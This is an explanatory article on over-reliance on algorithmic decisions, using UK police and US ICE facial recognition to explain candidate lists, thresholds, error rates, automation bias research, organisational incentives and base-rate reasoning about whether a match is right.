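# Over-reliance on algorithmic decisions in organisations: the evidence from facial recognition

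## How a face search produces a match, and who acts on it

Over-reliance on an algorithmic decision means giving a software prediction more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces all use such predictions and can rely on them too heavily. Facial recognition is the best documented case. Police, immigration officers and shop staff have arrested, detained or expelled people because software matched them with somebody else, often despite their own organisation's rule that a match proves nothing. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the software produces, which is less than the word "match" suggests, and who handles the result.

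### From a photograph to a ranked list

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, divides the process into three steps. The software first finds a face in an image. It then extracts the face's features and turns them into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. Finally, it compares this template with others and gives each pair a similarity score. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the search compares only the templates, not the photographs, and each algorithm uses its own kind of template. A police force that changes its software must therefore make new templates from the original photographs.

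In a police search, the picture of the unknown person is the probe image, and the stored pictures of known people form the reference database. The UK's Police National Database, which pools records from the country's forces, contains about 19 million custody images (pictures police take of people they detain), according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test of the database's search software. POST gives a lower figure, just over 16.5 million facial records. The software scores each reference image by its similarity to the probe image and returns the most similar ones as a ranked candidate list. The user can set the maximum length of the list and a threshold, which is the minimum similarity score an image needs to be returned.

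The software's maker chooses the scale for the similarity score, so the score can't be read as the probability that two pictures show the same person. POST describes thresholds that run from 0 to 1, but in a teaching example by Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the top candidate scores 3.142, and a probability can't exceed 1. Scores from different products are also not comparable. Some British live systems use a threshold of 0.6, but that figure alone does not make them less strict than another product set to 0.8.

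The person who submits the image also has some influence on the result. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a laboratory test of the Police National Database's software. Across thousands of searches, 28 probe images gave results that looked odd. The software had failed to find the eyes in some of these images, and in others a small face in the background had caused a false recognition. The testers could mark the eyes by hand and run the search again, as police users can.

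### Verification, stored images and live cameras

Phones and automatic passport gates use facial recognition for one-to-one verification. The software compares a face with the stored template of the person the user claims to be, and accepts the match if the score clears a fixed threshold. A police search is one-to-many. There is no claimed identity to check, so the software compares the face with the whole database, and the right person's picture comes first only if it outscores everyone else's. An accuracy figure for phones or passport gates therefore does not apply to a police search.

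Police run one-to-many searches in two main ways. Retrospective facial recognition uses a stored image after an event, typically a still from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. Live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and compares each face with a watchlist, usually a small set of images that police have compiled for that operation. A score above the threshold triggers an alert. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), in a companion report on another company's software, also describes a hybrid in which an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches the database on the spot. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance distinguishes these methods mainly by whether an officer chooses which face to submit, as in retrospective and mobile searches, or the system processes everyone who passes the camera, as in live recognition.

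A mistake also affects different people depending on the type of search. In live scanning, it affects the passer-by whom an officer stops. In a retrospective search, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match affects someone in the reference database, who may become a suspect in an unrelated case, and does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image.

### Why some face always comes first

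Suppose a reference database holds pictures of five people: Amir, Beth, Carl, Dana and Emma. The police run three searches, two with pictures of Dana and one with a picture of Frank, who is not in the database. The scores are invented.

| Reference image | Clear photo of Dana | Blurred still of Dana | Photo of Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Beth | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Carl | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
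| Dana | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emma | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

With no threshold, each search returns all five faces, ranked by similarity. Dana correctly heads the first two lists. Carl heads the third because he is the most similar of the five to Frank. The software is working properly, since one face must always rank first. If Carl were removed from the database, Beth would come first instead. An investigator who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether the top face belongs to the person in the picture or is just the most similar one in the database.

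At a threshold of 0.80, the search on Frank's picture returns no candidates, so Carl is not listed. The search on the blurred still also returns none, so the police miss Dana. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 returns both Dana and Carl. No threshold returns Dana without Carl, because Carl's score against Frank's picture is higher than Dana's score against her own blurred still. NIST (2019) described the same difficulty in its tests of real algorithms. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable, and a human had to decide. Those algorithms are now old, but blurred pictures are just as common today.

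The police usually do not know whether the person they are searching for is in the database. A custody database covers people the police have detained before, so a first-time offender may well be missing from it. If so, a search without a similarity threshold can return only wrong faces.

Grother distinguishes two kinds of search. In an "investigation", the threshold is zero and a person reviews the top candidates. In "lights out" identification, the system applies a threshold and treats any match that meets it as correct. An investigation makes sense for detectives if missing a culprit is worse than looking through some extra faces, but it relies entirely on the reviewer to reject the wrong ones.

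### The two error rates

Testers describe this trade-off with two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold. In the toy database at a threshold of 0.70, both searches for Dana return her and the only search for Frank returns Carl, so both rates are 100%. At 0.80, the true positive rate drops to 50% and the false positive rate to zero.

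The true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) both depend on the number of reference images (N) and the threshold (T). The TPIR also depends on how many candidates the system may return (R). The National Physical Laboratory therefore writes them as TPIR(N, R, T) and FPIR(N, T). Either rate is hard to interpret without those settings.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The rest of the picture appears once a threshold comes in. The table gives both rates as a number per 1,000 searches:

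| Threshold | Right person returned, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one more person in a hundred and makes false positives twelve times as common. At the lower threshold, nearly a third of searches for people who were not in the database returned a candidate. The photographs were mostly in focus and reasonably well posed. Some demographic groups had much higher false positive rates than others.

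For live scanning, the College of Policing defines these rates slightly differently. Its true recognition rate is the share of occasions on which someone on the watchlist walks past and the system correctly raises an alert. To measure it, police can put their own officers on a "Blue Watchlist" and send them through the crowd, since otherwise nobody would know whom the cameras had missed. Its false alert rate is the number of people who wrongly set off an alert as a share of everyone who passes, so one wrong alert among 1,000 passers-by gives a rate of 0.1%. None of these rates is the chance that a particular candidate is the wrong person, which also depends on how many of the people searched for were there to be found.

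### Who acts on the result

Several people make decisions between a candidate list and a conviction, and each should contribute something that the software cannot. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government factsheet, describes a procedure in which a specially trained operator first compares the returned faces with the probe image by eye and can reject them all. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and considers it alongside all the other evidence.

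The operator takes a trained second look at the same pictures. Even a perfect operator learns nothing about the crime from comparing them. The investigating officer is the first person who can bring in information from outside the photographs, such as where the suspect was that day. According to the government's *Summary*, search results are intelligence and not evidence, and before acting on a match police must always seek corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the event independently of the match.

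Live scanning compresses these roles into a few moments. An operator watches the alerts and helps an engagement officer on the street decide whether to approach the person flagged. Both should allow for anything that might have caused an error, such as dim light, a head covering or a lowered face. Unlike someone working from a CCTV still, the engagement officer can ask the person questions. The College of Policing counts an alert as confirmed, true or false, only after that encounter. Before making an arrest, the officer must go beyond the alert and form reasonable grounds for believing that the person is responsible for an offence.

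The government's factsheet leaves the next steps to the standard procedures for arrest, charge and prosecution. If there is an eyewitness, their memory of the event can be independent of the software, at least as long as nobody has shown them the software's candidate first. A prosecutor from outside the investigation assesses whether the evidence as a whole is strong enough to take to court. A judge tests it independently of both police and prosecution, and the defence can challenge it. In the United States a judge is often involved much earlier, because police who want an arrest warrant must first show probable cause, a reasonable basis for thinking that the person committed the crime. However, prosecutors and judges mostly work from what the police give them. If the police write in the file that they "identified" a suspect and leave out the face search, prosecutors and judges have no reason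 to ask what the score was or who else was on the list.

In a shop, a guard receives an alert that a customer resembles someone on the store's watchlist and immediately decides whether to watch the customer, approach them or tell them to leave. The guard should compare the two faces and consider what the customer is doing, but no investigator looks for corroboration and no court has to approve the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer whose customers were confronted and sometimes banned because of bad matches. In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a plan for a separate legal code for businesses that use the technology against crime.

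### How often police use it

UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, or about 24,000 a month. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports this figure from the police inspectorate HMICFRS. POST's count for 2024 was 252,798. About 74% of the searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. This is not a success rate, because a search can return a face even when the right person isn't in the database, as it did when Carl came top of Frank's list.

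Live scanning has spread more recently. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it by March 2026, and the number has since grown. Cambridgeshire's police scanned 56,000 faces in their first operations (Elworthy, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, September 2026). The Home Office is paying to triple the number of vans that carry the cameras. London's Metropolitan Police has also tried mounting cameras on street furniture, such as lampposts, in Croydon. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026), or roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put the same kind of camera in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

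## What counts as relying too much on a prediction

Most British police facial recognition searches return at least one possible match, so officers regularly have to decide how much weight to give it. Over-reliance means giving a match too much weight, whatever the outcome of the case. If a detective questions someone because of a good match, checks their alibi and lets them go, the detective has used the match properly, even though it was wrong. Jailing someone on the match alone is over-reliance even if the person is guilty, because doing the same in other cases will put innocent people in jail.

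Psychologists define automation bias as an individual's tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It is one cause of over-reliance, but an official may also rely too much on software because a manager has overstated its accuracy. Complacency is a failure to check the output, so the operator never sees the contrary evidence. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so divided attention mattered as well as trust.

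Officials' trust in a prediction is justified when they give it the weight it deserves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as intervening when outputs are wrong while trusting a system that works well. Under-reliance is also a common mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A police force that dismisses a strong match may leave a violent offender free.

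### When a prediction justifies an action

Suppose an official can either act on a prediction or leave the matter alone. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, given all the evidence. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is right and H the harm of acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting brings a benefit of p × B and a harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger only when

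p > H / (H + B)

How sure an official must be before acting depends only on the ratio of the harm a wrong action does (H) to the good a right one does (B). If the two are equal, the probability that the action is right must be above 50%. If the harm is nine times the good, the probability must be above 90%.

Suppose a camera recorded a burglar's face. Questioning an innocent person wastes an hour and may frighten them, which we can count as 1 unit of harm. Questioning the burglar may solve the case, which we can count as 4 units of benefit. Questioning a suspect is then justified if the probability that they are the burglar is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Jailing an innocent person can make them lose a job, a home or custody of a child, so we can count this as 90 units of harm, against 10 units of benefit for jailing the burglar. The probability needed to justify jailing is then 90/(90 + 10),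 or 90%. These units are illustrative, but any plausible choice makes the required probability far higher for jailing than for questioning.

We can estimate p for a face match from the National Physical Laboratory's error rates at a threshold of 0.80, if we assume that one in ten of the people the police look for is in the database. Out of 1,000 searches, 100 would be for people in the database and would return 99 correct candidates. The other 900 would return about 24 wrong ones, so a returned candidate would be correct about 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1.

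Other evidence changes that figure. Suppose the police find the stolen goods in the candidate's home, which is 20 times as likely if the candidate is the burglar. The odds that the candidate is the burglar rise to 80 to 1. Suppose instead that a hospital record puts the candidate elsewhere that night, which is 20 times as likely if the candidate is innocent. The odds then fall to 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Probability that the candidate is the burglar | Question them? (bar: 20%) | Jail them? (bar: 90%) |
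|---|---|---|---|
| Match alone | 80% | Yes | No |
| Match and stolen goods | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Match and hospital record | 17% | No | No |

The same match therefore justifies interviewing someone but not jailing them. In November 2026, a US federal judge similarly held that the constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky had jailed over a bad cheque, to sue the detective. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank.

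The rule has two limits. First, H and B are value judgements, but legal standards such as probable cause settle much of the answer in advance, so officers are not free to choose their own. Second, officials can usually check a match before deciding whether to act on it. Suppose the police hold 100 people who each have a 95% probability of being the right person, which is high enough to jail them under the rule. Five of them are innocent, and jailing those five does 450 units of harm. If a fingerprint check counts as 1 unit of harm per person and clears four of the five, checking everyone adds 100 units of harm and prevents 360. Skipping an easy and reliable check can therefore be over-reliance even when the match is probably right.

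### One officer's slip and an organisation's rule

An officer may over-rely on a match through haste or by misreading the screen. That mistake affects one case, and a colleague who reads the file can correct it. An organisation can also build over-reliance into its procedures, by telling staff to treat a match as settled or by leaving them no time to question it. Every officer who follows those procedures then makes the same error, even without automation bias. Training officers to be more sceptical won't help much while the organisation tells them to follow the match.

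Osorio's complaint alleges a lapse by one detective, since his department's written policy treated a match only as a lead. The best-known report of an organisational rule concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and its phone app, Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) matching service. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images. If the face search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search a fingerprint database, according to a privacy document that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. In that sequence, an agent who gets a wrong face match has no prompt to take the fingerprints that might expose the error.

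Common Dreams quotes a statement about the rule that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, gave to the news site 404 Media. Thompson said ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app's result contradicts it. This is a second-hand account from a political opponent of the programme, and it does not claim that officers are required to ignore such evidence.

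Still, calling the app's output "definitive" amounts to setting its probability, p, at 1. The decision rule then permits any action, however much harm a mistake would do, and no later evidence can lower p. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which lists the AI that ICE and the department's other agencies use, describes the output only as "possible matches".

The reported rule also departs from the department's earlier policy. In a letter to the department's privacy chief, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 24 other campaign groups cite a 2023 directive that barred staff from using face identification as the sole basis for enforcement (EPIC, 2025). They add that CBP, which developed the app, does not treat a match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the department removed a policy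 containing safeguards for facial recognition from its website in October 2025 and had not published a replacement by March 2026.

The best documented failure of the app happened in Woodburn, Oregon, where ICE detained a woman on 30 October 2025. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's later testimony that the app had returned two different names for her, both incorrect. According to the judge's opinion, as described in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the first search produced only a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The second search returned somebody else. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that image searches could not establish who she was and that only fingerprinting could have provided certainty.

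The app gave two incompatible names for the same woman, so at least one was wrong. This is strong evidence against calling a match definitive, but weaker evidence that the app causes wrongful detentions. She was already detained when the agents scanned her, according to 404 Media, and the officer who read the first result doubted it. ICE released her within a week, after her lawyers went to court.

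Agents do not always follow the app. Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a US citizen and Uber driver, told Mother Jones that agents at Minneapolis airport scanned his face in January 2026 and got a profile for somebody called "Ali". They tried again, failed to identify him and walked away. A crowd was filming them, which may have influenced their decision to leave. The campaign groups' letter mentions another citizen, whom officials said they could deport on the basis of "biometric confirmation of his identity". That case probably involved a different system, because the report dates from April 2025 and the department's inventory gives 20 May as the day Mobile Fortify went into operation.

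The department declined to discuss Abdullahi's case with Mother Jones, but called the app a lawful tool "to support accurate identity and immigration-status verification during enforcement operations". It did not say in that statement whether a match takes precedence over a birth certificate.

ICE was still using the app in late 2026. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (6 December 2026) lists it among the tools behind the agency's arrest drive, though its count of more than 100,000 uses dates from January. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years whatever their citizenship, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Judge Kasubhai's injunction of February 2026 stops ICE in Oregon from making warrantless immigration arrests without first assessing whether the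 particular person is likely to escape, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* explains. The injunction does not ban the app. ICE has appealed against it, and later against the order that let the case proceed as a class action, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group whose lawyers are working on the appeal.

The technology is spreading to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some forces already had it. According to coverage collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the app is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. An earlier app for local police, Mobile Identify, went further in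 removing judgement from officers by instructing them, after a scan, either to contact ICE or to let the person go. CBP stopped offering that app in December 2025. A bill proposed by Thompson, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, would confine both apps to ports of entry.

### The argument for following the software

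A rule of always following the software is not absurd. It has a serious argument behind it, which runs as follows:

1. Over many cases, the software's predictions are more accurate than the staff's own judgements.
2. Staff cannot tell which of the predictions are wrong.
3. When staff depart from a prediction, they are therefore more likely to add an error than to remove one.
4. So staff should follow every prediction.

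Decades of research support the first premise. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between trained professionals' forecasts and those of simple statistical formulas, of outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did clearly better than the professionals in a third to a half of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

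Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at picking out which facts matter but bad at combining them consistently. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. Dawes found that even crude formulas that weighted every factor equally could outdo expert judges.

However, these results concern formulas that researchers had tested against known outcomes in the kind of case the formulas were used for. An organisation needs a comparable test of its own system before it can assume the results apply. ICE had no such test to show when it deployed Mobile Fortify. The department's 2025 inventory lists the app as deployed and high-impact, but lists its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as "in progress". Mother Jones found no published error rate for the app.

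A face search estimates whether two pictures show the same person, but ICE wants to know that person's immigration status. The status comes from a record attached to the second picture, so even a correct match can give the wrong answer if the record is out of date, for instance because the person has since become a citizen.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviews studies in which professionals saw a formula's answer and could overrule it. They usually did worse than if they had accepted it every time, because they made too many exceptions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments and finds that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding people lowered performance when the AI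 was better than they were, but the combination outperformed both when the people were better.

A software fault in Pennsylvania provided a more direct test of whether staff can spot bad predictions. In Allegheny County, staff on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions. Although nobody had told staff about the fault, they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

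Staff could do this because they had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. The study shows that the second premise is false in at least some workplaces. However, it covers one office whose workers had long experience of the job, and it does not show that they could have caught errors from the score alone.

### Facts the software never had

The clearest case against following every prediction is when staff have information that the software lacks. Meehl himself recognised this. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should drop the formula's answer, because a broken leg is decisive here and too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula.

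Research on formulas supports this exception. In eight of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, the professionals predicted more accurately than the formula. Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the professionals having more information than the formula.

Staff can improve on software that is more accurate than they are on average, provided they override it only in cases such as those where they hold a relevant document it never received. Suppose the software gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and staff, working alone, get 800 right. They disagree in 200 cases, and the software is right in 150 of those. If staff override the software whenever they disagree, the total falls from 900 to 800. If they override it only in 40 cases where they hold such a document, and are right in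 36 of them, they correct 36 errors and add 4, so the total rises to 932.

A birth certificate is a good candidate for a broken leg, because it bears directly on citizenship and the face search takes no account of it. But ICE can reasonably reply that American birth certificates carry no photograph, so a certificate proves that somebody was born in the United States without proving that the holder is that person. People can also borrow or forge one. An officer who accepted every certificate without question would be relying too much on the certificates.

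But this is a reason to check the certificate, which officers can do by asking the holder about its details, contacting the office that issued it or taking fingerprints. It doesn't justify ignoring the certificate because of a face match, which can also be wrong. An officer with two conflicting pieces of imperfect evidence should be less sure than with either one alone.

The argument for deference also leaves out how much harm each kind of error does. Studies of this kind mostly count correct answers and treat all errors as equal. But an immigration officer who lets a deportable person go home can usually reverse the mistake, while detaining or deporting a citizen may do permanent damage. Even if following the app produced the most correct answers overall, the decision rule could still require a much higher probability that someone is deportable before an officer detains them.

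Another point in the argument's favour is that staff who are free to override the software may do so unfairly, believing a prediction about one group of people and doubting the same prediction about another. A fixed rule would prevent that. Researchers have tested whether staff do this.

### Whether officials defer in practice

The classic evidence for automation bias comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the researchers told the students that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students using it followed the recommendation about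 two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

Experience offers limited protection against over-reliance. In a companion experiment, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues gave professional airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire in a simulator. The pilots shut the engine down, even though its instruments showed nothing wrong. Shutting down an engine after a fire warning may be a sensible precaution when another engine is running, so this result is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first appears.

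Medical studies give a better idea of the size of the effect. *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled experiments on software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound.

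All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so training did not remove the effect. However, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so some of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped them.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments on whether people are more inclined to follow a prediction when they are told it came from an algorithm rather than from human experts. Participants in the Netherlands had to decide which of several teachers should lose a contract. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, together with other information that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that human experts had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the experts in either the first experiment,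 with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

The second experiment also found what the researchers call selective adherence, meaning that participants followed a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background. They did this as much with the experts' predictions as with the algorithm's. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

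This study shows that people did not trust a prediction more because it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. They may still give too much weight to predictions from any source, which the study did not test. It is often cited as showing that officials defer selectively and not blindly, but that claim goes further than the result. The finding about stereotypes comes from one experiment with members of the public and was not replicated among the civil servants. It is enough reason to take the worry about unfair overrides seriously, but requiring officials to always follow the prediction would have serious drawbacks as a remedy.

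These studies probably disagree largely because their participants had different workloads and different access to contrary evidence. The students in the flight simulator had several tasks to do at once and had to look for contrary evidence themselves. The Dutch participants had a single decision to make and saw the warning signs on the same page. The hotline staff in Allegheny routinely had independent information. Officials are more likely to catch a wrong prediction if contrary evidence reaches them without extra effort and they have time to read it. In the face-comparison experiments discussed later, reviewers have only the two pictures.

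Formal authority to decide is a weak safeguard by itself. Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can become over-reliant and complacent even when they keep the final say. Gaube and colleagues add that a badly designed review can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

### Why organisations defer

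Psychology cannot explain all over-reliance, because officials sometimes act on predictions they don't believe. In the Oregon case, for example, ICE agents used a second app, Elite, which maps people who have had some contact with the immigration system. According to Biometric Update, the judge's opinion quotes testimony that its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Agents still used it to choose where to operate. Automation bias is a poor explanation for this, since they knew the app was unreliable.

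Workload better explains why people rely too much on a prediction. An ICE agent testified in the same case that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Checking whether a suspect should be cleared takes time, and clearing one means one fewer arrest towards the target, so the agents had little reason to look for contrary evidence. Organisations with no such target can create similar pressure by buying software to save staff time and then cutting the hours staff would need to question its results. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources, clear responsibilities and the individual reviewer's skills among the conditions for effective oversight.

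Organisations also use numbers to defend themselves. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification mainly when outsiders distrust them. He calls it "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The Corps adopted stricter and more uniform cost-benefit calculations as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. Its engineers still trusted their own judgement, but they needed an answer that did not seem to depend on who gave it.

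This appeal is partly legitimate, because citizens have good reason to prefer a published calculation to an official's whim, and impersonal rules can restrain favouritism. But a calculation protects the public only if somebody can inspect and contest it. If an agency keeps the error rate secret and has no working appeals process, the calculation mainly protects the agency.

Blame gives individual staff a similar incentive. Staff who follow a wrong prediction can point out that they followed procedure, but those who wrongly override one have to explain a personal choice, perhaps after a child has died or a suspect has attacked again. In the earlier example, jailing the wrong person did 90 units of harm and jailing the right one brought 10 units of benefit, which set the bar for jailing someone at 90%. Suppose an official gets full credit for a right arrest but feels only a tenth of the harm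 of a wrong one. For that official, H is 9 and the bar falls to 9/(9 + 10), or about 47%. A rational official with an accurate view of the software can therefore still jail people on evidence that is far too weak.

When several organisations share a system, each can also pass responsibility to another. According to ICE's entry in the department's inventory, the agency did not train, test or evaluate the models behind Mobile Fortify. CBP owns and operates them, a Japanese company, NEC, supplies CBP with the technology, and the app "simply displays the results to ICE users". The agents who detain people can say that the match came from CBP, and CBP can say that it supplied only possible matches. Procedures within a single office can also make it easier to accept a prediction than to reject it. In Allegheny, a worker who accepted a very high score could proceed, while one who disagreed had to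 persuade a supervisor first.

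## Claims that a match is correct

Organisations often justify acting on a face match by citing the software's accuracy. That figure is an average over many searches or comparisons, not the probability that the one person an officer has to decide about has been matched correctly. Software with an accuracy of "99.9%" can produce mostly wrong matches, depending on what the percentage measures and how many of the people sought are in the database.

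### Four numbers that people confuse

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tested Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, by searching for members of the US Congress in a database of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. By the ACLU's own account, the database held 25,000 photographs and the test covered every member of Congress, or 535 people. Four different numbers describe the result:

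| Number | Meaning | In the ACLU's test |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | How alike the software rates two faces | At least 80% for every match |
| Error per comparison | How often the software matches two pictures of different people | About 1 in 480,000 |
| Error per search (the false positive identification rate) | How often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a candidate | About 1 in 19 |
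| Probability that a match is right | How often a returned candidate is the person sought | 0% |

The error rate per comparison assumes that each of the 28 members of Congress matched only one photograph. It is tiny because each search made 25,000 comparisons, which gave even a very rare error many chances to occur. The share of correct matches was 0% because of how the test was designed, as the ACLU had no reason to think any member of Congress was in the database. Police searches include some people who are in the database, so some of their matches will be correct.

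The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold, a "confidence" of 80%. Amazon objected that this setting suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. A stricter threshold would have removed many of the false matches but, as the ACLU replied, a police force that kept the default would have had the same problem.

### How likely a match is to be right

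Three quantities determine how often a returned candidate is the right person. Let s be the share of the people sought who are in the database, h the hit rate (the true positive identification rate) and f the false positive identification rate. Out of n searches, n × s are for people in the database, and n × s × h of those return the right person. The other n × (1 − s) searches are for people who are not in it, and n × (1 − s) × f of those return somebody else. Dividing the right candidates by all the candidates gives

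P(right) = s × h / (s × h + (1 − s) × f)

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It assumes that each search returns at most one candidate. It also ignores searches that miss a person who is in the database and return somebody else. Including those searches would make the probability slightly lower.

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches with software that has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows what happens as the share of people in the database falls:

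| Share of people sought who are in the database | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Probability that a candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first row, the probability happens to equal the hit rate, so someone who has seen only that case might conclude that matches from "90% accurate" software are 90% likely to be right. In the last row, five out of six candidates are innocent.

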